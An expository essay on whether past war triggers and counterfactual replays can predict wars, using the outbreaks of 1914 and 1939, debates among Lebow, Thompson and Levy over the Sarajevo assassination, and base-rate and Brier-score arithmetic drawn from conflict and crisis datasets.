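# The Limits of Historical Analogy and Counterfactual Simulation in Predicting War

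## What is meant by a trigger, an analogy and a simulated war

People who think we can predict what will set off the next war from what set off past ones have two main methods. Some compare a present crisis with a past one and expect it to end the same way. Others rebuild a past crisis as a game or a computer simulation, change some of the facts, and see whether war still follows. The usual examples for both methods are the two world wars, which began very differently.

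### How the wars of 1914 and 1939 began

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo. The head of Serbia's military intelligence was behind the plot, though the Serbian government had not approved it. *July Crisis 1914*, by the historian Annika Mombauer in 1914-1918-online, covers the next five weeks. Austria-Hungary's chief of staff demanded war on Serbia the day after the murder. Its foreign minister first wanted to know what Germany would do, and on 5 July an envoy took the question to Berlin. Kaiser Wilhelm II promised full support even if this led to war with Russia, a promise historians call the "blank cheque". On 7 July all the ministers meeting in Vienna except the Hungarian prime minister agreed to provoke a war by sending Serbia an ultimatum it would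 have to refuse. They held the document back until 23 July, partly because many soldiers were home for the harvest, and partly so that the French president, who was due to visit Russia, would be at sea when it arrived.

Serbia accepted nearly all the demands, but Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July. Russia, which saw itself as the protector of the Slavic peoples, had already begun to prepare its army, and by 1 August it was at war with Germany. The German war plan began with an attack in the west, so German troops entered Luxembourg on 2 August and Belgium on 4 August. Britain declared war on Germany the same day.

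In 1939 the decision to fight came before the incident used to justify it. Hitler had broken the Munich Agreement in March by seizing what remained of Czechoslovakia, and Britain and France had then promised to defend Poland. His pact with Stalin in August removed the danger of a Soviet attack. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *Germany invades Poland*, SS men dressed as Poles then staged attacks along the border, the best known at a German radio station in Gleiwitz. Alfred Naujocks, the SS man who led the Gleiwitz attack, described it in an affidavit for the Nuremberg trials, transcribed on the French history site PHDN. He said that Reinhard Heydrich, the chief of the security police, gave him the order on about 10 August. Heydrich wanted "actual proof" of Polish attacks for the foreign press, and said he expected Germany to attack Poland within days. On 22 August, according to a summary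 in the Nuremberg archive at Harvard Law School, Hitler told his commanders that he would provide a propaganda incident to start the war.

The code word reached Naujocks at noon on 31 August, and the raid was due at eight that evening. German forces invaded Poland the next morning without a declaration of war. Britain and France demanded that Germany withdraw. On 2 September, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, at first hoped that Berlin's silence meant Hitler was thinking it over, while his German counterpart, Joachim von Ribbentrop, doubted that Britain would act at all, according to the UK Government's history blog (2019). Britain and France declared war on 3 September.

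### The terms

The *onset* of a war is its start as a war between states. *Escalation* is the move of a dispute or war to a higher level of force or to more participants. In 1914 the onset came on 28 July, and escalation followed over the next week. In 1939 the onset came on 1 September. The British and French declarations of war two days later were escalation because they added participants, although there was very little fighting between those countries and Germany at first. This period became known as the "Phoney War" (Holocaust Encyclopedia, *Britain and France Declare War*). Onset and escalation pose separate forecasting problems. Someone who predicted in mid-July 1914 that Austria-Hungary would attack Serbia would have been right about the onset, but might still not have foreseen that Britain would be fighting within a week. In Mombauer's judgement, most of the leaders in Vienna and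 Berlin did not want the larger war but were willing to risk it.

A *trigger* is an event shortly before a war that sets off the decisions leading to it. Writers also call it a catalyst, a spark or a precipitant. *Underlying conditions* are the slowly changing circumstances, such as alliances, rivalries and the balance of power, that make war more or less likely. The Sarajevo assassination is the standard example of a trigger. The underlying conditions included an arms race, two opposed alliances, Austrian fears of decline, and a belief among German generals that they could beat Russia then but not for much longer. Historians still disagree about how much the assassination contributed to the war.

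The outbreak of war in 1939 fits this scheme badly. The invasion of Poland was the start of the war, not its trigger. The Gleiwitz raid came shortly before, but Hitler had already decided to invade. The raid was a *pretext*, an event used or staged to justify a war already decided on. The pact with Stalin is also hard to classify. It was only days old, so it hardly counts as a slow-moving condition, and it probably did far more than the raid to clear the way for the invasion. The Sarajevo assassination does not fit perfectly either. Austria-Hungary's chief of staff had regretted for years that his country did not fight Serbia in 1909, and he saw the murder as a welcome excuse. But nobody in Vienna had arranged it, and the foreign minister was not ready to move without German backing.

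A *historical analogy* is an inference that because a present case resembles a past one in some ways, it will also have a similar outcome. The past case is the *source case* and the present one is the *target case*. Take 1914 as the source and 1939 as the target. In July 1914 Berlin counted on British neutrality, but Britain fought. In September 1939 Ribbentrop doubted that Britain would fight, and a German diplomat reasoning from 1914 would have correctly predicted that it would. But in 1914 the British cabinet was divided and had promised France nothing definite, and the invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the war, whereas in 1939 Britain had already given Poland a public guarantee. The analogy therefore gives a correct forecast, possibly for the wrong reason, and this one success doesn't show whether it would work in another case.

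A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened if some past fact had been different. For example, on the morning in Sarajevo, a first assassin's bomb missed the archduke, and his hosts changed the route for the rest of the visit. Apparently nobody told the driver of the leading car, who followed the old route. As the cars reversed, the archduke's car stopped in front of Princip. If someone had told the driver, Princip would very likely have had no shot. The claim that Europe would then have stayed at peace is much bigger, and it needs an argument for each step in between.

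Another counterfactual concerns Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary in 1914. Some writers hold that if he had announced early on that Britain would support France, Germany would have accepted mediation. Mombauer's article in 1914-1918-online objects that we can only speculate about how Berlin would have reacted, and that Grey could not have made the announcement anyway because the cabinet would not have backed him. A counterfactual can fail because the consequence does not follow, or because the altered fact was never a real possibility. An easier case is the Gleiwitz raid of 1939. Without it almost nothing changes, since Heydrich was already expecting the invasion when he ordered the raid.

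A *replay* is a simulation that starts from the situation before a real past crisis, with or without changes. An organiser might assign the governments of 1914 to a group of players, give each the information that its government had on 28 June, and let them bargain, mobilise or declare war over a few hours. The organiser runs this exercise several times, then several more times with the archduke alive. If war breaks out in most of the first set of runs and few of the second, that is some evidence that the murder mattered, provided the players behave roughly as the real governments would have. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can also play the governments, which makes it easy to run one crisis many times. However, their training text includes many books and articles about how 1914 ended, so they may reproduce the known outcome instead of working it out from the situation given.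 This is called *recall*, and human players have a similar problem to a lesser degree.

### Explaining a war and forecasting one

An explanation of a war works back from the known outcome to its causes, whereas a forecast must be made from the causes visible today, before the outcome is known. Success at explaining wars does not guarantee success at forecasting them.

The political scientists Levy and Vasquez ask in *The Outbreak of the First World War* why the war began in 1914 and not before. Many of the conditions that scholars blame for it had been in place for years, yet the crises of 1905, 1908–09, 1911 and 1912–13 passed without a war among the great powers. An explanation that cites only rival alliances and aggressive generals would therefore have predicted war in those years too. Levy and Vasquez want an explanation that accounts for the earlier peace as well as the war.

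For a forecaster in Vienna on 29 June 1914, a low probability of general war would have been a sensible forecast. The last four crises had passed, the great powers usually settled such disputes by conference and mediation, and most observers thought this crisis would be managed too. The forecast would have been badly wrong, but no later explanation shows that the forecaster should have known better.

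The First World War is also hard to learn from because its documentary record is so large that, as the historian Paul Kennedy remarked, it can be made to support almost any theory. Levy and Vasquez add that scholars have often built a theory of war on the 1914 case and then used the same case to test it. The remedy is an *out-of-sample test*, which uses cases that played no part in building the theory. Such cases are hard to find because there have been few wars between states.

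### How rare wars between states are

The number of wars depends on how war is defined. The oldest standard dataset comes from the Correlates of War project, which the political scientist J. David Singer and the historian Melvin Small began. Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War* defines an inter-state war as sustained combat between the regular armed forces of two or more states, with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths. The project later required those deaths to occur within a twelve-month period. A state counts as a participant if it loses 100 troops or sends at least 1,000 into active combat.

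By that rule there were 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, or about one every two years. Stam, Reiter and Horowitz (2014), in *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, checked all 95 against the project's own criteria. In more than 30 percent of them, they found a need to revise whether the war belonged on the list, who took part, who started it or how it ended. They also divided the large wars into component wars, because listing a world war as one event merges its first onset, such as that between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, with everything that came after. The inter-state file on the project's data page, Correlates of War Project's *COW War Data, 1816 – 2007* (2010), still stops in 2007.

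The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) at Uppsala University in Sweden counts an armed conflict once it causes 25 battle deaths in a year and calls it a war at 1,000. *UCDP* (2026) records eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since the series began in 1946. These were only about one in eight of the 65 conflicts that involved at least one state that year, but the war between Russia and Ukraine alone accounted for about 62 percent of the world's battle-related deaths.

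| Conflict between states, 2025 | Uppsala | SIPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Russia–Ukraine | yes | yes |
| Iran–Israel | yes | yes |
| India–Pakistan | yes | yes |
| Cambodia–Thailand | yes | yes |
| Afghanistan–Pakistan | yes | yes |
| Israel–Syria | yes | no |
| Israel–Yemen | yes | no |
| United States and Britain–Yemen's Houthis | yes | no |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo–Rwanda | no | yes |

The Uppsala column follows the list in OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026). The other comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026), which counts six. Both totals are twice the previous year's, so the two institutes agree that the number rose but disagree about which cases to include. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, notes that the rise continued in 2026 with the war between the United States and Iran.

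Even so, these numbers are tiny compared with the number of wars that could have happened. About 195 states make nearly 19,000 possible pairs, and the Uppsala list for 2025 involves nine of them, roughly one pair in 2,000. The rate of new onsets is lower still, because some of those nine were already fighting in 2024. An outcome's *base rate* is how often it occurs across all comparable cases, so it depends heavily on which cases are counted as comparable. Most pairs of states are far apart and have nothing to fight over. The rate is much higher among neighbours with a border dispute, and higher again among neighbours already shooting at each other. A forecaster who picks the wrong comparison group can start with an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

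### Scoring a forecast

To say whether a method predicts war, one needs a way to mark its forecasts. The usual one is the *Brier score*, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened, where an event that happened counts as 1 and one that did not counts as 0. Suppose a forecaster gives one crisis a 70 percent chance of war, and war comes, and gives another 20 percent, and it does not:

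- First crisis: (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09
- Second crisis: (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04
- Brier score: (0.09 + 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.065

A perfect Brier score is 0, and lower scores are better. Always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.25, whatever happens. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a war never comes, a 95 percent forecast of it scores about 0.90, while a 60 percent forecast scores 0.36.

If one of 100 crises ends in war, a forecaster who gives every crisis the base rate of 1 percent gets a Brier score of 0.0099, which looks excellent. A forecaster who correctly narrows the danger to ten crises, and gives each of those 10 percent and the rest zero, scores 0.0090. The second forecaster knows a good deal more, but the scores differ by less than a thousandth of a point. A Brier score for forecasts of rare events such as war therefore means little unless it is compared with the score that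 the base rate alone would earn on the same cases.

### The steps from a past war to a forecast

Suppose that gunmen with ties to a neighbouring country kill a senior minister tomorrow, and a commentator warns of another 1914. To turn the comparison with the Sarajevo assassination into a probability of war that deserves attention, the commentator would have to take six steps, and an error in an early step would carry through to the end.

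1. Decide what the assassination did in 1914: whether the war needed it, or whether some other incident would have served.
2. Gather other triggers to set beside it, including those from *non-war crises*, which could have led to war and did not. Without them there is no telling how often murders of this kind lead to nothing.
3. Replay the past crisis, with human players or language models, with and without the trigger.
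4. Test the replay, to find out whether its results reflect the situation of 1914 or the players' habits, the organiser's rules or a model's recall.
5. Carry the lesson over to the new case, after checking that the two are alike in the respects that mattered and not merely in the ones that are easy to notice.
6. State a probability before the outcome is known, do the same for many other crises, and compare the Brier score with that of the base rate.

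## Whether the Sarajevo assassination was needed for war in 1914

A commentator who warns of another Sarajevo assumes that the murder of Franz Ferdinand caused a war that would not otherwise have happened. Scholars have disputed this for decades, partly because it combines a modest claim with a much stronger one. Almost everyone accepts the modest claim, that no war would have broken out in the summer of 1914 without the murder. The stronger claim is that the great powers would also have stayed at peace in the years that followed. Only those who accept both claims consider the murder one of the war's real causes, rather than just the event that set its date.

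Goertz and Levy (2005) collected the main positions in *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*. They frame the dispute in terms of *necessary conditions*, without which an outcome would not have happened. Calling the assassination necessary for the war is therefore a counterfactual claim. A *sufficient* condition guarantees the outcome, though other conditions might also have produced it. An outcome is *overdetermined* when two or more sufficient sets of causes are present at once, so it would still happen if one set were removed. Europe's division into hostile camps may have been overdetermined even if a particular event was still needed to start a war between them.

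### Lebow's three chains and two-year window

Richard Ned Lebow, a political scientist, argued for the ambitious claim in a 2000 article and again in a chapter of the same book. He traces the war to three chains of events that developed largely independently. Germany faced the prospect of fighting France and an increasingly powerful Russia at the same time. Austria-Hungary faced changes in the Balkans that threatened its security abroad and its stability at home. Russia had lost a war to Japan in 1904–05, gone through a revolution in 1905 and then suffered diplomatic humiliations.

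Each chain eventually changed how the leaders at the end of it saw their position, first in Russia and then in Vienna and Berlin at about the same time. Lebow argues that if the Austrian and German shifts had been as little as two years apart, Austria-Hungary would have been less intent on destroying Serbia, or Germany less willing to encourage it. He puts the dangerous overlap at about two years. By 1916 or 1917, the German plan to beat France before turning on Russia would no longer have worked. The generals would have had to prepare for a defensive war, and German diplomats to behave more cautiously in a crisis.

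Even inside the window, Lebow thinks, an ordinary crisis would not have been enough. He lists six ways in which the murder changed matters in Vienna and Berlin, and judges that all six were probably necessary:

1. It presented Austria-Hungary's leaders with a challenge that they felt they had to answer with force, because a weak answer would encourage their enemies at home and abroad.
2. It shocked both emperors, Franz Joseph and Wilhelm II, and made them readier to approve drastic measures.
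3. It removed Franz Ferdinand, the most important opponent of war in Vienna.
4. It may have been what changed the mind of the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, about risking a war.
5. It allowed Bethmann Hollweg to win over the German socialists, and he would not have risked war without them.
6. It let Wilhelm and Bethmann Hollweg move towards war in small steps, believing at first that a European war was unlikely and at the end that others were to blame for it.

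Some of these depend on the murder much more than others. The archduke's removal required his death, but the socialists supported the war mainly because Russia had mobilised first and Germany seemed to be defending itself, and a different quarrel in the Balkans could have led them to the same position. The small steps were also possible in any crisis that began with an Austrian demand on Serbia. Lebow's list is good evidence that the murder suited the purposes of people who were considering war, but weaker evidence that nothing else would have.

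### The case that another trigger would have come

The British historian F. H. Hinsley thought that if Sarajevo had not led to a great war, some other crisis soon would have. The historian Paul Schroeder went further. In 1972 he called the war "massively overdetermined", and in his chapter for Goertz and Levy he asks what could have kept the peace. In his view, governments would have had to stop competing for power and rely on rules. Each would first have had to believe that the others would do the same, or that someone would protect it if they did not, and no government in 1914 had good reason to believe either. He borrows the image of Galloping Gertie, a suspension bridge in Washington State whose swaying reinforced itself until it collapsed in 1940. On this view, crises like that of July 1914 were part of the swaying, so it makes little sense to blame any one of them.

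The historian William Mulligan, in *First World War*, points to 44 years of peace among the great powers before 1914. This is a difficulty for Schroeder, because anyone who thinks the system made war nearly unavoidable in 1914 has to explain what had become worse by then.

William Thompson, a political scientist who studies rivalries between states, replied to Lebow in *A Streetcar Named Sarajevo* (2003). The title comes from a remark by McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser. The United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam after an attack on an American base at Pleiku in 1965. "Pleikus are streetcars", Bundy said, meaning that if you wait for one, it will come along.

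Thompson argues that before 1914 several pairs of powers regarded each other as dangerous rivals: Austria-Hungary and Serbia, Austria-Hungary and Russia, Germany and Russia, Germany and France, and Germany and Britain. Alliances and shared enemies tied these rivalries together, so a dispute between one pair drew in the others. In Thompson's account, this arrangement regularly produced serious crises, and the murder at Sarajevo was one of them. Thompson compares this to what the sociologist Charles Perrow called a system accident. In a plant with many closely connected parts, nobody can predict which valve will stick, but sooner or later some small fault will spread.

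Thompson and Lebow agree that several chains of events interacted, and that the interaction was more dangerous than the sum of its parts. They disagree about whether the trigger came from outside those chains. The history of Bosnia and Croatia supports Thompson's view, because political murder was a predictable result of the quarrel over the South Slavs. In June 1910 a young Bosnian Serb, Bogdan Žerajić, shot at the governor of Bosnia and then killed himself, and in 1912 and 1913 other young nationalists attacked the governors of Croatia. But none of those attacks came close to starting a war, as Lebow would expect, because the victims were less important than Franz Ferdinand.

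In his own chapter, Levy accepts most of Lebow's account, including that Germany was losing its chance of winning a war on two fronts. But he thinks Lebow's peaceful Europe of 1917 is extremely unlikely, because German leaders knew this too and, pressed by the generals, would have found another opportunity for war before the chance was gone. Levy thinks their fear of losing that chance is probably the most important reason why a general war came in 1914 and not in any of the earlier crises.

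Whether he is right depends on how firmly Germany's civilian leaders had made up their minds, and the evidence from the last weeks before the murder is mixed. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, recalled that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had urged him that spring to bring about a war soon, and that he had refused. In Vienna, a foreign ministry official, Franz von Matscheko, finished a memorandum on 24 June that proposed a diplomatic campaign, with German help, to isolate Serbia. After the murder the ministry revised it and sent it to Berlin with Austria-Hungary's request for support. So before the murder, Germany's general staff was asking for war, but neither foreign ministry was planning one.

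The Gleiwitz raid does not prove that the German government of 1914 would have staged a pretext, because Hitler had already decided on war and Bethmann Hollweg had not. Levy says that the leaders of every great power preferred a peaceful settlement to a world war. He also argues that Germany would not have supported an Austrian attack on Serbia unless it had expected Britain to stay neutral in the early stages of a continental war. Levy's later opportunity would therefore have required the same mistaken belief about Britain.

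### Which cause carries more weight

If the war needed both a powder keg and a spark, Goertz and Levy propose a way to decide which mattered more. They argue that the rarer of two necessary conditions is the more important cause. In their example, a smoker lights a cigarette in a house with a gas leak, and the house explodes. The match and the gas were both necessary, but the smoker has lit thousands of matches without harm, so people say the leak caused the explosion. On an oil rig, where gas is often present, people blame the worker who lit the cigarette. Courts in most Western legal systems reason similarly.

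Both sides use this rule. Those who play down the assassination say that crises were common in Europe before 1914, so crises were the matches and the state of Europe was the gas. Lebow replies that a suitable crisis was rare because it needed all six features on his list. He also limits the period in which such a crisis could have led to war to about two years, while other scholars think it lasted from roughly 1912 to 1918.

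Shortening the window helps Lebow's argument less than it seems to. It leaves less time for a trigger to occur, but it also makes the dangerous state of Europe much rarer, which under the rule should make that state a more important cause.

Another weakness of the rule is that an event's rarity depends on how it is described. Crises were common in Europe, crises involving Serbia less so, and only once did men with Serbian connections kill the heir to a great power's throne. Any event is unique if described in enough detail. To avoid this problem, one has to describe the trigger only by the features that influenced the people who chose war. Lebow's list of six features tries to do that, and the dispute over how many of them were required is more useful than the one over whether "crises" were frequent.

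Thompson objects that discussing necessary conditions distracts from measuring how much each factor contributed. His objection has some force for forecasters. If the right kind of trigger is common, they can make a good estimate of the risk of war over the next ten years from alliances and rivalries, without following the daily news. If it is rare, the same alliances and rivalries may last for decades without a war, and most warnings based on them will be false alarms.

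### The streetcar calculation

Simple arithmetic shows how much of the dispute is about time. If each year has an independent chance *q* of a crisis that could set off a general war, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one such crisis in *n* years is therefore 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Chance in each year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
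|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 10 percent | 23 percent | 40 percent |
| 20 percent | 36 percent | 67 percent | 89 percent |
| 50 percent | 75 percent | 97 percent | 99.9 percent |

Nobody knows the value of *q*, so these figures are only illustrations. At 20 percent a year, a second streetcar probably does not come within Lebow's two years, but almost certainly comes within ten. Two scholars could therefore agree about how often dangerous crises occurred and still disagree about whether the assassination was necessary for war, if one thinks Europe would have stayed explosive for two years and the other for ten.

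The record of earlier crises gives a rough idea of *q*. Europe went through four major crises from 1905 to 1913 without a general war. If each had had a 50 percent chance of ending in one, the chance of getting through all four would have been only 6 percent. At 20 percent each, it would have been 41 percent. It seems likely, then, that most of these crises were not very close to a general war, or that Europe became much more dangerous towards the end of the period.

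The same calculation can be applied to Lebow's six features. If a typical crisis had an even chance of having each feature, independently, only one crisis in 64 would have had all six, and the chance of a suitable one within two years would have been between 1 and 2 percent. If the chance of each feature was 80 percent, about a quarter of crises would have been suitable, and the two-year chance would have been 22 percent. The features were surely not independent, since an event that outraged one emperor was likely to outrage the other, so the true chance would be higher. Still, the gap between 2 and 22 percent shows how much Lebow's conclusion depends on guesses that archival evidence cannot settle.

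Levy in effect objects that *q* would not have stayed the same. Suppose German leaders had become more willing to exploit a crisis as their military advantage declined, raising *q* from 20 percent in 1915 to 60 percent in 1916. The chance over the two years would be 68 percent, nearly double the 36 percent in the table.

Even a suitable crisis does not always end in war. Zagare (2009), in *Explaining the 1914 War in Europe*, works through the later stages of the July crisis with a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. He treats Austria-Hungary and Germany as one player, the Challenger, and Russia and France as the other, the Defender:

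1. The Challenger accepts things as they are or makes a demand. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July and shelled Belgrade the next morning.
2. The Defender gives way, responds in kind or escalates. Russia responded in kind, with a partial mobilisation aimed only at Austria-Hungary.
3. The Challenger stops there, which leaves a limited conflict, or escalates. Austria-Hungary could have accepted mediation, or the Kaiser's proposal that it occupy Belgrade and halt. It carried on.
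4. The Defender gives way or escalates in turn. Russia mobilised its whole army, which its leaders understood would probably mean war with Germany.

In Zagare's reading, no government had made an irrevocable choice by 27 July, and a limited conflict was still quite possible on the 29th. He thinks the general war came because Vienna and Berlin both believed that Russia would ultimately stand aside. He therefore considers the war unintended but not accidental. Levy is more pessimistic, and thinks the leaders had very little room for manoeuvre and that the chance of avoiding war was real but slim.

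In the streetcar calculation, this means multiplying *q* by the chance that a suitable crisis ends in a general war. If that chance is one half, the 20 percent becomes 10 percent, and the chance of war is 19 percent over two years and 65 percent over ten. Anyone who thinks Vienna and Berlin could easily have stopped in late July 1914 should also think that a later crisis might have passed without a general war. Hinsley's confidence that a great war was close is justified only if crises were frequent and leaders would have handled them badly.

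### What was different from 1912–13

Levy returned to the question with Mulligan in *Why 1914 but Not Before?* (2021), which compares July 1914 with the crises of 1912–13. The comparison is a good one because the alliances and most of the people in charge were the same. Those people included the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, and chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, as well as Bethmann Hollweg, Moltke, Grey and the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov. The quarrel was also still about how far Serbia could grow and whether Russia would protect it.

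In the autumn of 1912 Serbia and its Balkan allies attacked the Ottoman Empire, and Serbian troops reached the Adriatic. Austria-Hungary insisted that they leave and that Albania become independent. Austria-Hungary and Russia both strengthened their forces near their shared border. The ambassadors of the great powers met in London, Serbia gave up its port, and in March 1913 Austria-Hungary and Russia agreed to reduce their troops. In October 1913 Austria-Hungary gave Serbia eight days to withdraw from Albanian territory, and Serbia withdrew.

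By the following summer, Serbia had almost doubled in size, Russia was about to begin a large expansion of its army, and Austrian ministers had seen an ultimatum get a quick result where conferences had been slow. Any of these changes could help explain why the outcome was different, and none of them depended on the murder. Berlin also went from advising restraint in February 1913 to offering full support in July 1914, but it made that offer after the murder and in answer to Vienna's request.

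The murder also deprived Vienna of an advocate of peace, Franz Ferdinand, and Levy and Mulligan give weight to this loss. The archduke was not fond of Serbs, and in December 1912 he briefly favoured military action. But from early 1913 he argued steadily against attacking Serbia, because he expected it to bring war with Russia, which he thought could ruin both dynasties. As heir to an emperor in his eighties, he was hard to ignore and an effective counterweight to Conrad, who had repeatedly called for war. In July 1914 the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, was the only leading figure to resist, and he gave way within two weeks.

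A different provocation would therefore have been a different experiment from the real one, because the archduke would have been there to argue about it. This also affects the smallest change to the story of that morning. If the driver had kept to the right route, the first assassin's bomb would still have gone off and wounded several people. Vienna would still have had an attack on its heir by young men who had got their weapons in Belgrade, but it would have had the heir as well. Four situations need separating:

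| | Archduke alive | Archduke dead |
|---|---|---|
| **No attack linked to Serbia** | The visit passes quietly | He dies of an illness in June 1914 |
| **Attack linked to Serbia** | The bomb misses him and Princip gets no shot | What happened |

Comparing only the quiet visit with the real event, even by replaying the crisis with players, cannot show whether the outrage or the loss of the archduke's advice made the difference. If the war came mainly from the outrage, the failed bombing, which the archduke survives, should often lead to war. If it came mainly from losing him, the failed bombing should usually pass without war, as the crises of 1912–13 did.

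Even a convincing answer would be hard to apply to other cases, because the comparison covers only a few crises among the same governments within two years. It can show that Franz Ferdinand's absence probably mattered in Vienna, but it includes no other deaths of cautious leaders, so it can't be used to estimate how often such deaths lead to war.

### Tests for a claim about what would have happened

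James Fearon's *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991) proposes standards for arguments of this kind. A researcher with very few cases cannot compare enough of them to isolate a cause, and must either add more cases or imagine one in which the cause is missing. In practice, most who explain a single war do the second without admitting it. Fearon wants them to state the imagined case openly and support it with facts and general principles. He also requires that the altered fact be compatible with everything else the argument relies on. An early promise by Grey to support France fails this test, since the cabinet would not have backed it.

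*Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), edited by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin, sets out six tests for counterfactual arguments. The argument should state clearly what changes and what follows. The principles that connect the change to the result should be consistent with each other and with the change. The change should alter as little known history as possible. The reasoning should agree with well-established theory and with well-established statistical patterns. The argument should also have implications that are testable against other evidence.

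Lebow relies most on the requirement that a counterfactual change little. In his chapter for Goertz and Levy, he allows only small changes that do not strain our sense of what was possible at the time, and he notes that most royal processions in the twentieth century kept to their intended routes. In this respect, the counterfactual in which the archduke survives is close to ideal, because it needs only a better-informed driver who does not stop the car, whereas removing the arms race would need changes in several countries over many years.

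But a small change at the start does not make the later steps any more likely. Lebow's path from a driver who knows the route to a Europe at peace in 1917 requires that no other suitable crisis occur, that Germany not create one, and that Russian strength make Germany cautious instead of desperate. If each of these has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 51 percent. Levy adds that the powers of 1914 were so closely connected that small changes could have had enormous and unpredictable effects, and concludes that nobody can confirm such claims with any confidence. That objection applies equally to his own view that Germany would have found another opportunity.

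Archives can sometimes help test a counterfactual. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy believed that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would not have sent missiles to Cuba if Kennedy had been firmer in earlier confrontations, and this belief influenced American policy for years. Evidence that emerged in the Gorbachev era suggested the reverse, that Khrushchev sent the missiles secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared that the American navy would stop them. Such evidence can exist when the counterfactual is about one person who left records of his reasons, but mostly not when it is about what a continent would have done over three years.

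### How imagining an alternative makes it seem likelier

Lebow describes an experiment in which he and Tetlock asked foreign policy specialists when some kind of peaceful ending to the missile crisis became inevitable, and when all the more violent endings became impossible. These are logically the same question, since a peaceful ending is inevitable exactly when no violent one is possible. Although the two questions were almost side by side in the questionnaire, the experts systematically saw considerably more room for things to have turned out otherwise when asked about the violent endings.

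In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Lebow reported that experts gave a violent end to the Cuban missile crisis a higher probability after breaking it down into specific scenarios, such as limited fighting around Cuba, a wider conventional war and a nuclear exchange. The total should not have changed, because the scenarios only divide up the original category. Some experts ended up with probabilities that contradicted one another. Experts who were comfortable with loose ends were more prone to this than those who preferred tidy explanations, but the second group tended to dismiss alternatives too quickly.

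This complicates the advice to imagine other outcomes in order to correct for hindsight. Lebow (2009), in *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction*, recommends the practice as a way to recognise how contingent many political outcomes are. It probably weakens the feeling that war in 1914 was inevitable, but it can also make a peaceful 1917 seem more likely simply because someone has described it well. Lebow later wrote a book of such descriptions, *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!*. According to The Washington Times (2014), it offers one alternative century better than the real one, in which the world war never happens, and one worse. Readers who conclude that peace was likely can check this by picturing a few ways a general war might have started by 1917, estimating the chance of such a war, and seeing whether that figure and their estimate for peace add up to 100 percent.

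## How triggers are chosen, and what is lost by studying only wars

People who want to know what sets off wars usually start with the wars and look at what came just before each one. Their list might include the assassination at Sarajevo, the fighting at the Marco Polo Bridge that began the war between Japan and China in 1937, and the Gleiwitz raid of 1939. This method leaves out incidents that did not lead to war. Social scientists call this *selecting on the outcome*.

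The list can show what share of wars followed an incident. A forecaster needs to know what share of incidents led to war, and the two can be very far apart. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, connects them:

Chance of war after an incident = (share of wars that followed an incident × base rate of war) ÷ share of all cases with an incident

A list of wars supplies only the first of the three numbers on the right, the share of wars that followed a given trigger. If every war had followed a border shooting, that share would be 100 percent. But if shootings happened on some border every week, the chance of war after the next one would still be tiny.

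### Counting crises as well as wars

The International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project, which the political scientists Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld directed for decades, records crises whether or not they ended in war. Its *Version 16* (2025) covers 512 crises from 1918 to 2021, so it leaves out the July 1914 crisis.

By the project's definition, a state is in crisis when its leaders see a threat to basic values, a limited time to respond and a heightened probability of military hostilities. The trigger is the event that first makes some state's leaders see all three. The codebook by Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2003), *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*, sorts triggers into nine types, from verbal, political and economic acts up to non-violent military moves, violence against an ally and direct attacks. When Pakistan moved a brigade to within 15 miles of the Poonch district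 of Kashmir in 1951, that was a non-violent military trigger. The Chinese ambush of Soviet troops on the Ussuri River in 1969 was a violent one. The codebook also grades the violence in each crisis on four levels, from no violence through minor and serious clashes to full-scale war.

Rao (2026), in *Revenge of the Experts*, worked out how often the crises since 1945 reached each step. Roughly a quarter involved no violence, a third minor clashes and another quarter serious clashes, and 17 percent became full-scale wars. The opening move made a large difference:

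| How the crisis began | Share that reached serious clashes or war |
|---|---|
| Violent act, direct or indirect | 61 percent |
| Verbal, political or economic act | 23 percent |
| Non-violent military move | 19 percent |

Rao gives percentages and not the number of crises behind them, but it is possible to derive approximate counts. About 42 percent of all crises reached serious clashes or war. If 22 percent of those without a violent trigger did so, then a little over half of all crises must have begun with violence. For every 100 crises, that gives roughly these numbers:

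| | Serious clashes or war | Less than that | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began with violence | 32 | 20 | 52 |
| Began without violence | 10 | 38 | 48 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

Someone who studied only the serious cases would find that 32 of 42, or 76 percent, began with violence. A forecaster who has just heard of a violent incident needs to know how often such incidents become serious. Of the 52 cases that began with violence, 32 did, or about 62 percent.

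The gap is wider for full-scale war. Only 17 of the 100 crises became wars. Even if all 17 had begun with violence, the chance of war after a violent trigger would be 17 in 52, or about a third, while the share of wars that began with violence would be 100 percent.

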